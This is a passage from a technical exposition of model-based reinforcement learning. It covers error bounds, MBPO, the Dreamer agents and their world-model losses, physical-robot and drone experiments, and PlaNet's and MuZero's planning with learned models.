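That condition is hard to meet. For a robot on an open floor, starting 1 centimetre further along means finishing 1 centimetre further along, so L_f is at least 1. With γ = 0.99, K then has to stay below about 1.01, so the policy can hardly react to where the robot is. A real policy's reactions often shrink the error by bringing the robot back on course, but in the worst-case calculation any reaction counts as a possible source of more error. Timor and colleagues leave open the case where γK is 1 or more.

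They also compared the bound with actual gaps in return across 525 test configurations: 150 synthetic problems and 375 versions of a standard control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. In each, they altered the true dynamics and reward by known amounts, ran the same policy in both versions, and compared the gap with the bound. The bound held every time, as it must if the proof and the code are right, but its median size was about 65 times the actual gap (29 times in the linear problems and 286 times in the synthetic ones). In a few configurations the gap came within 0.1% of the bound, so the bound is usually loose because errors rarely combine in the worst possible way. The tests used only deterministic dynamics and didn't cover model exploitation, since no policy had been trained to seek out the errors.

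Measuring the reward model's error separately from the dynamics model's helps when deciding what data to buy. In a synthetic control task, Timor and colleagues found that doubling the data cut the reward model's squared error almost in half but the dynamics model's by only about 7%. This fits the fact that predicting a next state, which consists of many numbers, is harder than predicting a single reward. They derived a formula for dividing a budget between the two kinds of data. With worst-case constants, it gave a ratio roughly 2,000 times the one they measured, but its general form held up when they used measured sensitivities instead.

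If errors in the learned reward are random and average to zero, a standard policy-gradient method provably still updates the policy in the right direction on average, and more rollouts reduce the remaining noise. But if the learned reward is consistently too high for some behaviour, no number of rollouts will remove the bias.

### A bound that includes the change in policy

The simulation lemma has no term for where the model's training data came from. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, replaced the worst-case error with one that an engineer can estimate. Their ε_m is the model's average error over the states that the data-collecting policy visits, taken at the time step where this average is highest. They estimate it by testing the model on recordings held back from training. Averages can hide bad predictions in places the old policy never went, so the bound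 also needs ε_π, the largest total variation distance between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data. If rewards are at most r_max, the new policy's real return is at least its return in the model minus

C = 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π/(1−γ).

If training raises the return in the model by more than C, the real return must rise as well. The formula accounts for policy-induced shift by weighting policy change twice as heavily as model error in its larger term. C can be large relative to the possible returns. With r_max = 1 and both model error and policy change at 0.01, C is 5.8 when γ is 0.9, where the maximum return is 10. When γ is 0.99, C is 598 and the maximum return is only 100.

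Much of C comes from running the model over the whole horizon, so shorter rollouts reduce it. Lobel and Parr give a version of their bound for a fixed number of undiscounted steps. With δ = 0.01, it puts at most 0.1 of a possible 5 units of reward at risk over five steps, and at most 113 of a possible 200 over two hundred steps. But a five-step rollout from the robot's usual starting point would not get near the dock.

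Janner and colleagues therefore use *branched rollouts*. The computer picks a state from the recordings of real experience, which may come from anywhere along a real trajectory, and the current policy acts in the model from there for k steps. Sutton's Dyna, in which each hypothetical experience lasts one step, is the case k = 1. The penalty for branched rollouts is

2r_max [ γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1−γ)² + (γᵏ+2)ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m+2ε_π)/(1−γ) ].

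The terms with γᵏ shrink as k grows. They arise because an older policy produced the starting states, which matters less the longer the new policy has been in control. The term with k grows because every step in the model adds error. Apart from a common factor, going from k to k+1 steps lowers the γᵏ terms by γᵏε_π and raises the k term by ε_m + 2ε_π, which is always larger. Taken literally, the theorem implies that k = 0 is best, which means not using the model.

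This recommendation pessimistically assumes that the model's error grows by twice the change in policy. Janner and colleagues measured the growth instead. They trained models on data from one policy, continued to improve the policy, and tested the models on the later policies' states without retraining them. The error rose as the policies moved away from the original one, but more slowly for models trained on more data. More data made the models better on both familiar states and nearby unfamiliar ones.

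If ε_m′ is the model's error on the new policy's own states, an extra model step improves the bound whenever γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m′, so the best k is positive if the model is accurate enough. For example, with γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m′ = 0.05, the bound is best at 69 steps. However, this bound is no longer guaranteed to hold, because ε_m′ is now an estimate based on past behaviour. The calculation justifies using the model for some steps, but Janner and colleagues still had to choose the number by experiment.

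### MBPO

The resulting method is model-based policy optimization, or MBPO. It is a Dyna loop with the following steps:

1. Train the model on all real transitions collected so far.
2. Take one action in the real environment with the current policy and store the result.
3. Pick 400 real states at random from the store, and run the policy in the model for k steps from each.
4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the imagined transitions.
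5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and return to step 1 after every 1,000 real steps.

The policy updates use soft actor-critic (SAC), an existing algorithm that needs no model. SAC also trains a second network to estimate the long-run value of each action. Because this network estimates the rewards that come after a rollout ends, the policy can learn from rollouts of a few steps to take actions whose rewards come much later. The network's estimates spread backwards from state to state, as they did in Sutton's maze.

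In the published algorithm, the policy learns only from imagined transitions. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), practical versions add real transitions to counter the model's bias, and use roughly 5 to 20 imagined transitions for each real one once the model is reliable enough.

### Seven models instead of one

MBPO's world model is an *ensemble* of seven neural networks. Each learns from its own random resample of the real data and predicts a bell curve for the next state and reward. The width of the curve represents randomness in the environment itself, such as a wheel that sometimes slips. The networks tend to agree where real data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce, so differences between them reflect a lack of data. At every imagined step, MBPO picks one of the seven at random and draws the next state from its prediction.

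Picking one of the seven networks at random for each imagined step makes errors harder to exploit, as raising the temperature did in the Doom experiment. Suppose one network has a robot gaining speed when it drags a wheel, and the other six don't. A policy that drags a wheel then benefits on about one imagined step in seven and loses time on the rest. The policy can still fully exploit an error that all seven networks share. For example, if the recordings contain no collisions, all seven may let the robot pass through the table. MBPO also doesn't discourage the policy from entering states where the networks disagree. Later methods penalized such uncertainty when training policies on a fixed dataset.

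An ensemble can also make exploitation worse. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues, 2020) studied algorithms that deliberately choose the most favourable model in an ensemble, so that the agent explores whatever looks promising. The paper found that such an algorithm can fixate on the least accurate models, which makes most of the experience it learns from worthless or even harmful. MBPO avoids giving the most optimistic network extra influence by choosing a network at random.

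### What MBPO achieved in 2019

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that served as the real environment, on tasks that included controlling a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. Several earlier model-based methods had used shorter episodes because their long rollouts drifted too far. On the ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It learned the hopper and walker tasks from the equivalent of 14 and 40 minutes of real-time movement. Its final performance was close to that of the best model-free methods. PETS, which plans with a similar ensemble instead of training a policy, had trouble on larger bodies such as the ant. The learning curves are averages of five runs.

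MBPO updates its policy far more often per real step than SAC usually does, so Janner and colleagues tested whether the extra updates explained its speed. They ran SAC on the hopper with equally frequent updates and no model. It learned slightly faster than usual but far more slowly than MBPO, so most of the gain came from the imagined data.

On the hopper, the best schedule began with single-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps as the model improved. (On other tasks the length stayed at 1 or grew to 25.) Using single steps throughout preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained worse policies than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. The theory correctly favoured short rollouts, but its bounds did not predict that a single step would do so well.

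To look for model exploitation, Janner and colleagues ran a trained hopper policy in both the model and the simulator and compared its returns. The two were highly correlated. Across all the tasks, returns in the model tended to be lower than real ones, whereas exploitation would make them higher. They suggest that a policy may not exploit the model at all if rollouts are short enough. Short rollouts give the policy few steps in which to steer the model into a strange state, and each new rollout starts from a real state.

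These results depend on favourable conditions. MBPO's model receives a compact list of joint positions and velocities, so it doesn't have to work out the relevant information from images. The agent also keeps collecting real data throughout training. Without new data, starting rollouts from recorded states would protect the policy less as its behaviour moved away from the recordings.

A single rollout length for all states is also crude, since a model may be reliable on open floor and poor near the furniture. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO by estimating where the model is accurate and adapting the rollouts accordingly. The recordings determine both where the model is accurate and where imagined rollouts begin. Longer rollouts show more of what the current policy would do, but they also take the imagined data further from the data the model learned from.

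## Dreamer: short imagined rollouts in a compact state

MBPO's model received joint positions and velocities directly, but if a robot has only a camera, its world model has to work out from images both where the robot is and what will happen next. Danijar Hafner and his collaborators built a series of agents for this case, starting with PlaNet in 2018 and continuing with three versions of Dreamer between 2019 and 2023. Like MBPO, Dreamer starts its imagined rollouts from real experience and keeps them short. However, its rollouts consist of latent states, so it doesn't have to generate images while training the policy.

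### A state in two parts

PlaNet introduced the world model that all three versions of Dreamer use, the *recurrent state-space model*, or RSSM. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, split the latent state into a deterministic memory, h, and a stochastic latent, z, which the computer draws at random from a probability distribution. In the notation of the third Dreamer, the model does the following at each time step t:

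1. Update the memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
2. If there is a real image, infer the latent from it: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
3. Predict the latent without the image: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
4. Predict the reward, r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ), and whether the episode continues, ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
5. During the model's own training, rebuild the image: x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Here aₜ₋₁ is the action just taken and xₜ is the image (or other sensor reading) that follows it. The recurrent network f is deterministic. The encoder q turns the memory and the image into a distribution over latents, and p stands for the networks that make predictions. The sign "~" means "drawn at random from", and a hat marks a predicted quantity. The flag c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends.

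Suppose the robot's camera sees the table and then the robot turns away. The memory h can carry the table's position forward for many steps. When a door comes into view, h may contain nothing about whether the door is open, so the model needs a distribution over z that covers both cases.

Hafner and colleagues tested on six simulated control tasks whether the model needs both parts. A purely deterministic model can't represent several possible futures, and they argue that this makes its errors easy for a planner to exploit. At every step, a purely stochastic model has to redraw everything it should remember, and it tends to lose that information. Both parts mattered on all six tasks, and without the stochastic part the agent did not learn at all. They suggest this may be because the tasks look random to an agent that can't see the full state. They also suggest that the noise may give plans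 a safety margin, as a higher temperature did in the Doom experiment.

Dreamer uses its world model to train a policy, whereas PlaNet used its model for planning. The second version of Dreamer, from 2020, took on Atari games. *MuDreamer* (2024) summarises its main change as replacing the earlier bell-curve latents with categorical ones. A categorical variable takes one of a fixed number of values, so the model can assign a 95% probability to "door closed" and 5% to "door open" without blending the two.

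### Where imagined and real states part

During real experience, the model uses the latent z inferred from the image. An imagined rollout has no image, so the model uses the predicted latent ẑ instead and feeds it into the next memory. The recurrent network, the reward predictor and the policy are the same in both cases, so this substitution is what makes imagined states differ from real ones. If the robot is about to reach the table and p draws a latent that means "clear floor", the memory at the next step describes a robot that has kept rolling.

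Training brings the two latents together by means of the KL divergence, which earlier measured the distance between policies. Here it compares two distributions over latents:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) ln [q(z) / p(z)],

where the sum runs over all possible values of z. Take a latent with just two values, "blocked" and "clear", and an image of the table that leads the encoder to give "blocked" a probability of 0.9. If the prediction made without the image gives "blocked" 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.37. If it gives "blocked" only 0.1, the divergence is 1.76, so a confident mistake costs much more than an admission of uncertainty.

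Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. It trains the world model by minimising the following loss, averaged over recorded sequences and summed over their time steps:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ])

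L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ])

The prediction loss, L_pred, is small when the latent state contains enough information to recover the image, the reward and the continuation flag. The other two losses contain the same KL divergence but differ in the position of sg, or "stop gradient", which makes training treat whatever is inside its brackets as fixed. L_dyn moves the prediction towards the latent inferred from the image, while L_rep moves the inferred latent towards the prediction, a tenth as strongly. L_rep therefore pushes the encoder towards latents that are easy to predict.

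Encouraging predictable latents is risky because the most predictable latent never changes and contains no information about the room. The small weight on L_rep and the max both guard against this. The max switches off both KL terms while the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so training concentrates on L_pred.

DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into both q and p. Hafner and colleagues added this to prevent sudden spikes in the KL losses, but it also ensures that no value of a latent variable has zero probability. In the Doom experiment, no temperature could restore an event to which the model gave zero probability. In DreamerV3 with 64 values per latent variable, each value has a probability of at least one in 6,400. A collision that depends on several variables changing together may still almost never appear.

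The KL loss measures how much the new image revealed beyond the prediction, so a low value does not show that imagined rollouts are accurate. In a world with chance events, even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. If a monster fires 5% of the time and nothing signals when it will, the divergence is about 3 nats when a fireball appears and 0.05 when it doesn't. At best, training can match p to the frequencies in the recordings.

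The loss also tests only one-step predictions, always from a memory built on latents from real images. In an imagined rollout, the memory builds on predicted latents, so errors can compound. Hafner and colleagues raised this problem in the PlaNet paper and devised an extra loss, latent overshooting, that trains predictions several steps ahead. It helped several other model designs, but the RSSM turned out not to need it. As with MBPO's tests on held-back recordings, a low average loss also gives no information about states missing from the recordings.

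### Fifteen steps and an estimate of the rest

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, replaced PlaNet's planner with a policy and a value network, which these papers call the actor and the critic. The critic v(s) estimates the return that the current policy will collect from latent state s = (h, z) onwards. One round of learning in imagination goes as follows:

1. Draw sequences of real experience from the store and compute their latent states with the encoder.
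2. From each of these states, let the policy choose actions and the model predict the next latent states and rewards, for about 15 steps.
3. Ask the critic for the value of every imagined state.
4. Combine the predicted rewards and values into λ-returns.
5. Update the critic and the policy with those returns.

DreamerV3 trains on batches of 16 sequences with 64 steps each. If it starts a rollout from every recorded state, as the first Dreamer does, one update uses 1,024 rollouts and about 15,000 imagined steps.

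The critic matters so much because DreamerV3 sets γ to 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps. With a constant reward, the first 15 steps account for only 4.4% of the discounted return, so a policy trained on the rewards from those steps alone would be very short-sighted. But a rollout of several hundred steps would let errors compound, for the reasons given in the previous section.

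A *λ-return* combines estimates that hand over to the critic at different points in the rollout. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, write it as a calculation that runs backwards from the last imagined state, s_H:

V_Hᵏ = v(s_H), and before that Vₜᵏ = rₜ + γ[(1−λ) v(sₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁ᵏ],

where the superscript k only marks V as a λ-return, rₜ is the predicted reward for the move from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. DreamerV3 uses λ = 0.95, and also multiplies γ by the continuation flag so that no value flows back from beyond the end of an episode.

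Suppose an imagined rollout takes the robot through three moves, from s₁ to s₄, with γ = 0.9. The designers have added a reward of 0.1 for crossing a line on the floor, which happens on the second move, so the rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0. The last state is two moves from the dock, and the critic correctly values it at 0.9. The critic has not caught up for the earlier states and gives v(s₂) = 0.5 and v(s₃) = 0.6. Working backwards:

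- From s₄: 0.9
- From s₃: 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.81
- From s₂: 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.81) ≈ 0.82
- From s₁: 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.82) ≈ 0.72

A weighted average of three simpler estimates for s₁ gives the same result. The estimates that use the critic's value after one, two and three moves are 0.45, 0.58 and 0.75, and their weights are 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.9025. Lowering λ makes the result depend more on the critic and less on the model's later predictions. In a 15-step rollout with λ = 0.95, the estimate that uses all 15 steps gets about half of the weight.

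The critic then learns to predict 0.72 for s₁. In the first Dreamer it minimised the squared difference from this target, and in DreamerV3 it outputs a probability distribution over possible returns and raises the probability of the target. The policy learns from the difference between the λ-return and the critic's existing estimate. If v(s₁) was 0.40, the first move turned out 0.32 better than expected, and the update makes that move more likely in s₁. In full, DreamerV3's policy update increases

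Σ { [(Vₜᵏ − v(sₜ)) / max(1, S)] ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + η H[π(· | sₜ)] }.

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives to the chosen action. S is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, and dividing by it keeps large rewards from producing oversized updates. H is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its choices over more actions, and η = 0.0003 sets how strongly training rewards higher entropy. The first Dreamer instead passed gradients back through the model to calculate how a small change in each action would alter the later imagined values.

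The world model stays fixed during these updates. Wu and colleagues explain that if the policy's objective could also adjust the model, the model's predictions would become wrong and too optimistic. The update could raise the predicted return by making the model's table softer instead of finding a route around it.

*Dream to Control* offers evidence that the critic helps Dreamer learn from short imagined rollouts. On 20 simulated control tasks with camera images, Hafner and colleagues report an average score of 823 for Dreamer after 5 million real steps, compared with 332 for PlaNet. D4PG, the best competitor without a model, scored 786 after 100 million steps. When they varied the length of the imagined rollouts, Dreamer's performance changed much less than that of PlaNet or of a version of Dreamer without the critic.

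Even with short rollouts, the effects of a model error can spread beyond 15 steps. If the model lets the robot pass through the table, the critic learns a high value for the states in front of the table, and later rollouts that end in those states spread the false value to earlier states. DreamerV3 partly guards against this by also training its critic on sequences of real states and rewards, with a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for imagined sequences.

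### New data from the newest policy

Dreamer runs all of this inside a Dyna loop. The 2019 version alternates a block of training updates with one real episode, in which the current policy acts with random noise added to its actions. Dreamer then adds the episode to its store. The new data limit policy-induced shift because the model trains on states that the policy has started to visit, and future rollouts begin from those states.

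Hafner and colleagues tested how much this matters in PlaNet by comparing the normal agent, which collected data using its latest model and planner, with a version that acted at random. Data from the latest model and planner helped on all six tasks, and the agent could not learn three of them (swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, and walking) without it. Random play had been enough for Take Cover, but random actions rarely get a two-legged body upright, let alone walking. PlaNet uses a planner instead of a trained policy, but the same problem of missing data applies to both.

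DreamerV3 fills each training batch with the newest sequences first, then adds random ones from a store of up to 5 million steps. The older sequences should also reduce the forgetting that Schmidhuber described in 1990. The drawback is that the agent discovers the model's mistakes by acting on them. For example, a robot that has learned to drive through an imagined table will hit the real one at least once before the model improves. New data also protect less against model errors when the policy changes a great deal between two rounds of collection, or when the states that matter are so rare that even the newest data contain few of them.

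### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

The first Dreamer handled only continuous control, such as setting the torque of a joint, and the second surpassed human performance on Atari games. DreamerV3 aimed at breadth. Hafner and colleagues applied it with the same settings to eight groups of tasks, each agent training on a single graphics processor:

| Group | Tasks | Real steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
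| Atari games | 57 | 200 million | Better overall than MuZero, a planning system, with far less computation |
| Atari with little data | 26 | 400,000 | Below EfficientZero, above the other methods compared |
| ProcGen (games with random levels) | 16 | 50 million | Level with the best specialised method |
| DMLab (3D mazes and puzzles) | 30 | 100 million | Better than two earlier methods with 1 billion steps |
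| Control from joint readings | 18 | 500,000 | Best reported |
| Control from images | 20 | 1 million | Best reported |
| BSuite (diagnostic tests) | 23 | varies | Best reported |
| Minecraft diamond | 1 | 100 million | First success from scratch |

To work across such different tasks, DreamerV3 mostly had to keep numbers in a manageable range. A reward may be 1 in one game and 10,000 in another, and a network that suits the first may become unstable on the second. DreamerV3 compresses large values with a function called symlog, sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which turns 10,000 into about 9.2 and barely changes values close to zero. Hafner and colleagues removed such techniques one at a time on 14 tasks and found that each one helped on average, and that the world model's KL terms helped most.

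Performance fell much more when the researchers stopped the image-reconstruction loss from shaping the latent state than when they did the same with the reward and value predictions, so most of what the policy needed came from learning to describe the world in general. They also trained models with between 12 million and 400 million parameters. The larger models reached higher scores and needed less real experience, which is consistent with better prediction, but the comparison did not measure prediction error. The paper illustrates accuracy with videos in which the model is given five frames of a maze or a four-legged robot and predicts the next 45 from the actions alone.

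In the Minecraft task, the agent starts in a newly generated world and has up to 30 minutes to find a diamond. It first has to obtain other items, such as wood, a stone pickaxe and an iron pickaxe, and it receives one point for each of 12 milestones. Earlier systems relied on recordings of human players or on an adaptive curriculum, a set of training tasks that changes as the agent learns. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about nine days of training. None of the three model-free algorithms that Hafner and colleagues tuned for comparison found one. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points per episode, and the best of the three averaged 7.1.

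At the end of training, the agents still found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, whereas an experienced human needs about 20 minutes to find one. The environment was also easier than the normal game in some ways, since the agent did not have to hold down a key for a long time to break a block. In Scientific American (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Keyon Vafa praised the results and called learning such varied tasks with one algorithm "a notoriously hard problem".

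At 20 steps per second, a 15-step rollout in Minecraft covers three quarters of a second, and the effective horizon is about 17 seconds. A reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its value, so neither the imagined rollouts nor the critic can connect the first piece of wood with a diamond 20 minutes later. The rewards for intermediate milestones make that connection, because each milestone is close enough to the previous one for the critic to account for it. Short rollouts were enough here with a good critic and a well-placed series of rewards, but Dreamer would probably not have obtained a diamond if the diamond alone had been rewarded.

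The peer-reviewed paper on DreamerV3 is *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). DreamerV3 remains a common reference point, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats it as representative of methods that learn in a latent world model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap present its successor, Dreamer 4, as the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data. Dreamer 4 is discussed later, with the methods for fixed datasets.

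### Learning to walk without a simulator

All of these environments are computer programs that can run quickly and reset after a failure. Wu and colleagues tried the second version of Dreamer on four physical robots, without a simulator and with the same settings for all four. Each robot kept moving while a separate process trained the world model and the policy on the data it collected.

A four-legged robot with 12 motors, trained with Dreamer, started on its back. It could roll over after 5 minutes, stand 20 minutes later, and walk forward at the required speed after about an hour. When it reached the edge of the training area, a person had to move it but did not change its posture. SAC, the model-free algorithm on which MBPO builds, learned to roll over in the same hour but did not learn to stand or walk.

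Wu and colleagues then began to knock the robot over with a large pole. This was a deployment shift, since the pushes came from outside and the earlier data contained nothing like them. Within 10 minutes of further training, the robot could withstand light pushes and quickly roll back onto its feet after hard ones. The policy couldn't do this when it had just learned to walk, and gained the ability because data collection and training continued. The result comes from a single training run and doesn't separate improvements in the world model from improvements in the policy.

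With Dreamer, two robot arms learned to move objects from one bin to another using camera images, with rewards only for grasping and dropping objects. One arm reached 2.5 objects per minute in 8 hours and the other 3.1 in 10 hours, close to the rate of people operating the arms by remote control. The model-free methods learned to grasp an object and drop it back into the same bin. On the fourth robot, which had to roll to a fixed spot, a model-free method did about as well as Dreamer.

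One arm stood near large windows and had trained after dark. When the sun rose, strong light and shadows changed the images and performance collapsed. The arm recovered after about 5 more hours of training, and then did better than before. This was faster than learning from scratch but much slower than the walking robot's adaptation to pushes. Wu and colleagues do not explain why the arm adapted more slowly. The two robots differ in many ways. For example, the walking robot acts 20 times per second and the arm about once every two seconds, so the arm collects new data far more slowly.

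The researchers also turned some of the imagined rollouts back into pictures. In one, a motionless orange ball turns green. This mistake need not hurt the policy, because a green ball earns the same reward for the same movements. A mistake that changed the picture just as much but put the ball in the other bin would matter a great deal.

### A drone that flies on predictions

Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, tested how the variety of the training environment affects a DreamerV3-style model and its policy. Their quadrotor drone has to reach a target without hitting anything. Ten times per second, it receives a depth image, in which each pixel gives a distance, and readings of its position and motion.

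The training environment was a hand-written simulator of a room with five upright panels. The researchers varied how the panels were placed: always in the same layout, in one of five layouts, in continuously changing positions spread evenly over the room, or in positions drawn independently at random. For each scheme they trained a separate world model on exploratory flights, and then trained a policy in that model's imagination while continuing to adjust the model with new simulated data. They tested each policy over 200 simulated episodes per setting, including a new one with ten panels, and then flew it on a real drone without further training:

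| Panels in training | Success, one fixed layout | Success, independent random positions | Success, ten panels | Real L-shaped corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed layout | 99.5% | 75.0% | 54.5% | 0 of 3 |
| Five layouts | 88.0% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 3 of 3 |
| Evenly spread positions | 97.0% | 89.5% | 72.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Independent random positions | 91.5% | 88.0% | 67.0% | 3 of 3 |

The policy trained in a single layout was the best in that layout and the worst almost everywhere else. In a real corridor with five panels, much like the simulated room, all four policies succeeded in all three of their flights, passing through a gap of 0.95 metres. In an L-shaped corridor with industrial objects instead of panels, the single-layout policy failed every time. Tests in the first corridor alone would not have revealed this difference. Three flights per policy are enough to expose this failure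 but too few to rank the other three policies. The policy trained on five layouts succeeded in all three flights in the L-shaped corridor, but in simulation it handled ten panels hardly better than the single-layout policy.

Before policy training, the model trained on independent random positions gave the most accurate predictions across the different settings, but the policy trained on evenly spread positions had the highest success rates overall. Its five-point lead with ten panels could be due to chance. Zanatta and colleagues also compared their policies with PPO, a standard model-free algorithm. After a million steps, the world-model policies succeeded in 88% to 99.5% of episodes in their own settings, while PPO had not succeeded once. PPO needed between 1.9 and 7.5 million steps to catch up. After 15 million, it was ahead in every setting, by 0.1 percentage points with one fixed layout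 and by 10.4 with five layouts. The million steps appear to exclude the exploratory flights used to train the world models beforehand.

One experiment cut off the drone's sensor input in flight. After 2.5 seconds of real input, the policy received only the model's predictions of the depth image and the drone's motion. With each of the four models, the drone came close to a target 12 metres from the start without a collision. In a longer flight through a corridor with obstacles, 2.5 seconds of real input alternated with 5 seconds (about 50 steps) of prediction alone. The drone covered 24.7 metres in 27.9 seconds and spent 66% of that time without sensor input.

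During such a window, the policy reacts to where the model places the drone, so its reactions can't correct a drift in the real position. The mean squared error of the predictions rose 60%, from 0.030 in the first half-second to 0.048 beyond five seconds, and fell again once the sensors returned. The error grew slowly compared with what the worst-case theorems allow. However, the obstacles stood still, and the error is averaged over the whole prediction, most of which may be plain wall. Predicting a panel edge half a metre out of place would add little to that average but could still make the drone crash.

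## MuZero and planning with a learned model

Dreamer uses its world model to train a policy, whereas planners such as PlaNet and MuZero use theirs to choose each action. Planning can also suffer from model exploitation, in which an action sequence looks best only because the model mispredicts its outcome.

### The cross-entropy method

PlaNet has no policy network, so Hafner and colleagues had it choose actions with the cross-entropy method, a search that starts with random guesses and gradually concentrates on the better ones. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, ran PlaNet with settings that make each decision work as follows:

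1. Compute the current latent state from the latest image and the memory.
2. Set up a wide bell curve over actions for each of the next 12 steps.
3. Draw 1,000 sequences of 12 actions from these curves.
4. Run every sequence through the model and add up the predicted rewards.
5. Keep the 100 sequences with the highest totals, and refit the centre and width of each curve to them.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been ten rounds.
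7. Carry out the first action of the resulting plan, observe the result, and start again.

One decision takes 120,000 model steps, which is feasible because the search runs entirely on latent states. Hafner and colleagues chose this search method partly because it solved all their tasks when it planned with the true dynamics, so any failure with the learned model would suggest a problem with the model.

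The plan ignores everything after its last step. If a robot is 20 moves from its dock and only the dock gives a reward, all 1,000 candidates score zero and the search has no basis for choosing among them. Refitting also concentrates the search on the model's errors. If the model lets the robot pass through a table, sequences that go through the table will be among the best 100, and later rounds will draw more like them. Replanning corrects the robot's position but doesn't correct the model, so when the robot is stuck against the table, the next search starts from the right place but may again produce a plan that drives forward.

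### How MuZero searches

AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), searched with a perfect simulator because it had the rules of each game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

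The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state s⁰. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f gives the state's value v and a *policy prior* p, which assigns a probability to each action before any search. The superscript counts steps inside the model, so sᵏ is the hidden state after k steps.

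MuZero uses these functions in a Monte Carlo tree search. Each node of the tree is a hidden state and each branch an action. The search grows the tree by one node per simulation:

1. Start at s⁰ and keep following the branch with the highest score until it leads out of the tree.
2. Apply g to get the reward and the new hidden state, and f to get that state's prior and value.
3. Combine the rewards along the path with the new value, and use the result to update the average value of every branch on the path.

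The score in step 1 is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where Q is the branch's average value so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P is its prior probability. N(s, a) counts the visits to the branch, N(s) counts the visits to all branches from that state, and c is about 1.25. The second term gives rarely tried actions a bonus in proportion to their prior. An untried action with a prior of 1% has a bonus of only 0.09 after 50 visits and 0.36 after 800, so the search may never try it if other actions look good.

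MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It then acts in the real environment, favouring the actions that the search visited most, and searches again after the next observation.

### Training on reward, value and policy

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, computes s⁰ from the real observations, and applies g for five steps using the actions that the agent really took. The loss compares the predictions at each step with what the recording contains:

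l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here u is the observed reward. The value target z is the final result in a board game. In Atari it is the discounted sum of the next n real rewards plus the search's value estimate for the state after them. The policy target π is the share of visits the search gave each action, so the prior learns to predict the outcome of the search. The last term, scaled by the constant c, keeps the network's weights θ small.

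MuZero's loss doesn't compare hidden states with the real world. Unlike the latent states of Dreamer's recurrent state-space model, MuZero's hidden states can leave out anything that doesn't help predict reward, value or policy. They don't need to represent board positions in a recognisable way.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041% of a human tester's. R2D2, the best earlier method, used no model and scored 1,921%.

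Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the length of the search after training. In Go, the learned model did as well as a perfect simulator even when MuZero searched for 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. In Atari, scores improved only slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off, which the researchers tentatively attribute to a less accurate model. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, where it chose actions using only the policy network.

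### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical account of models like MuZero's. Their definition uses the *Bellman update*, which computes a state's value from the reward and the value of the next state. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, it is

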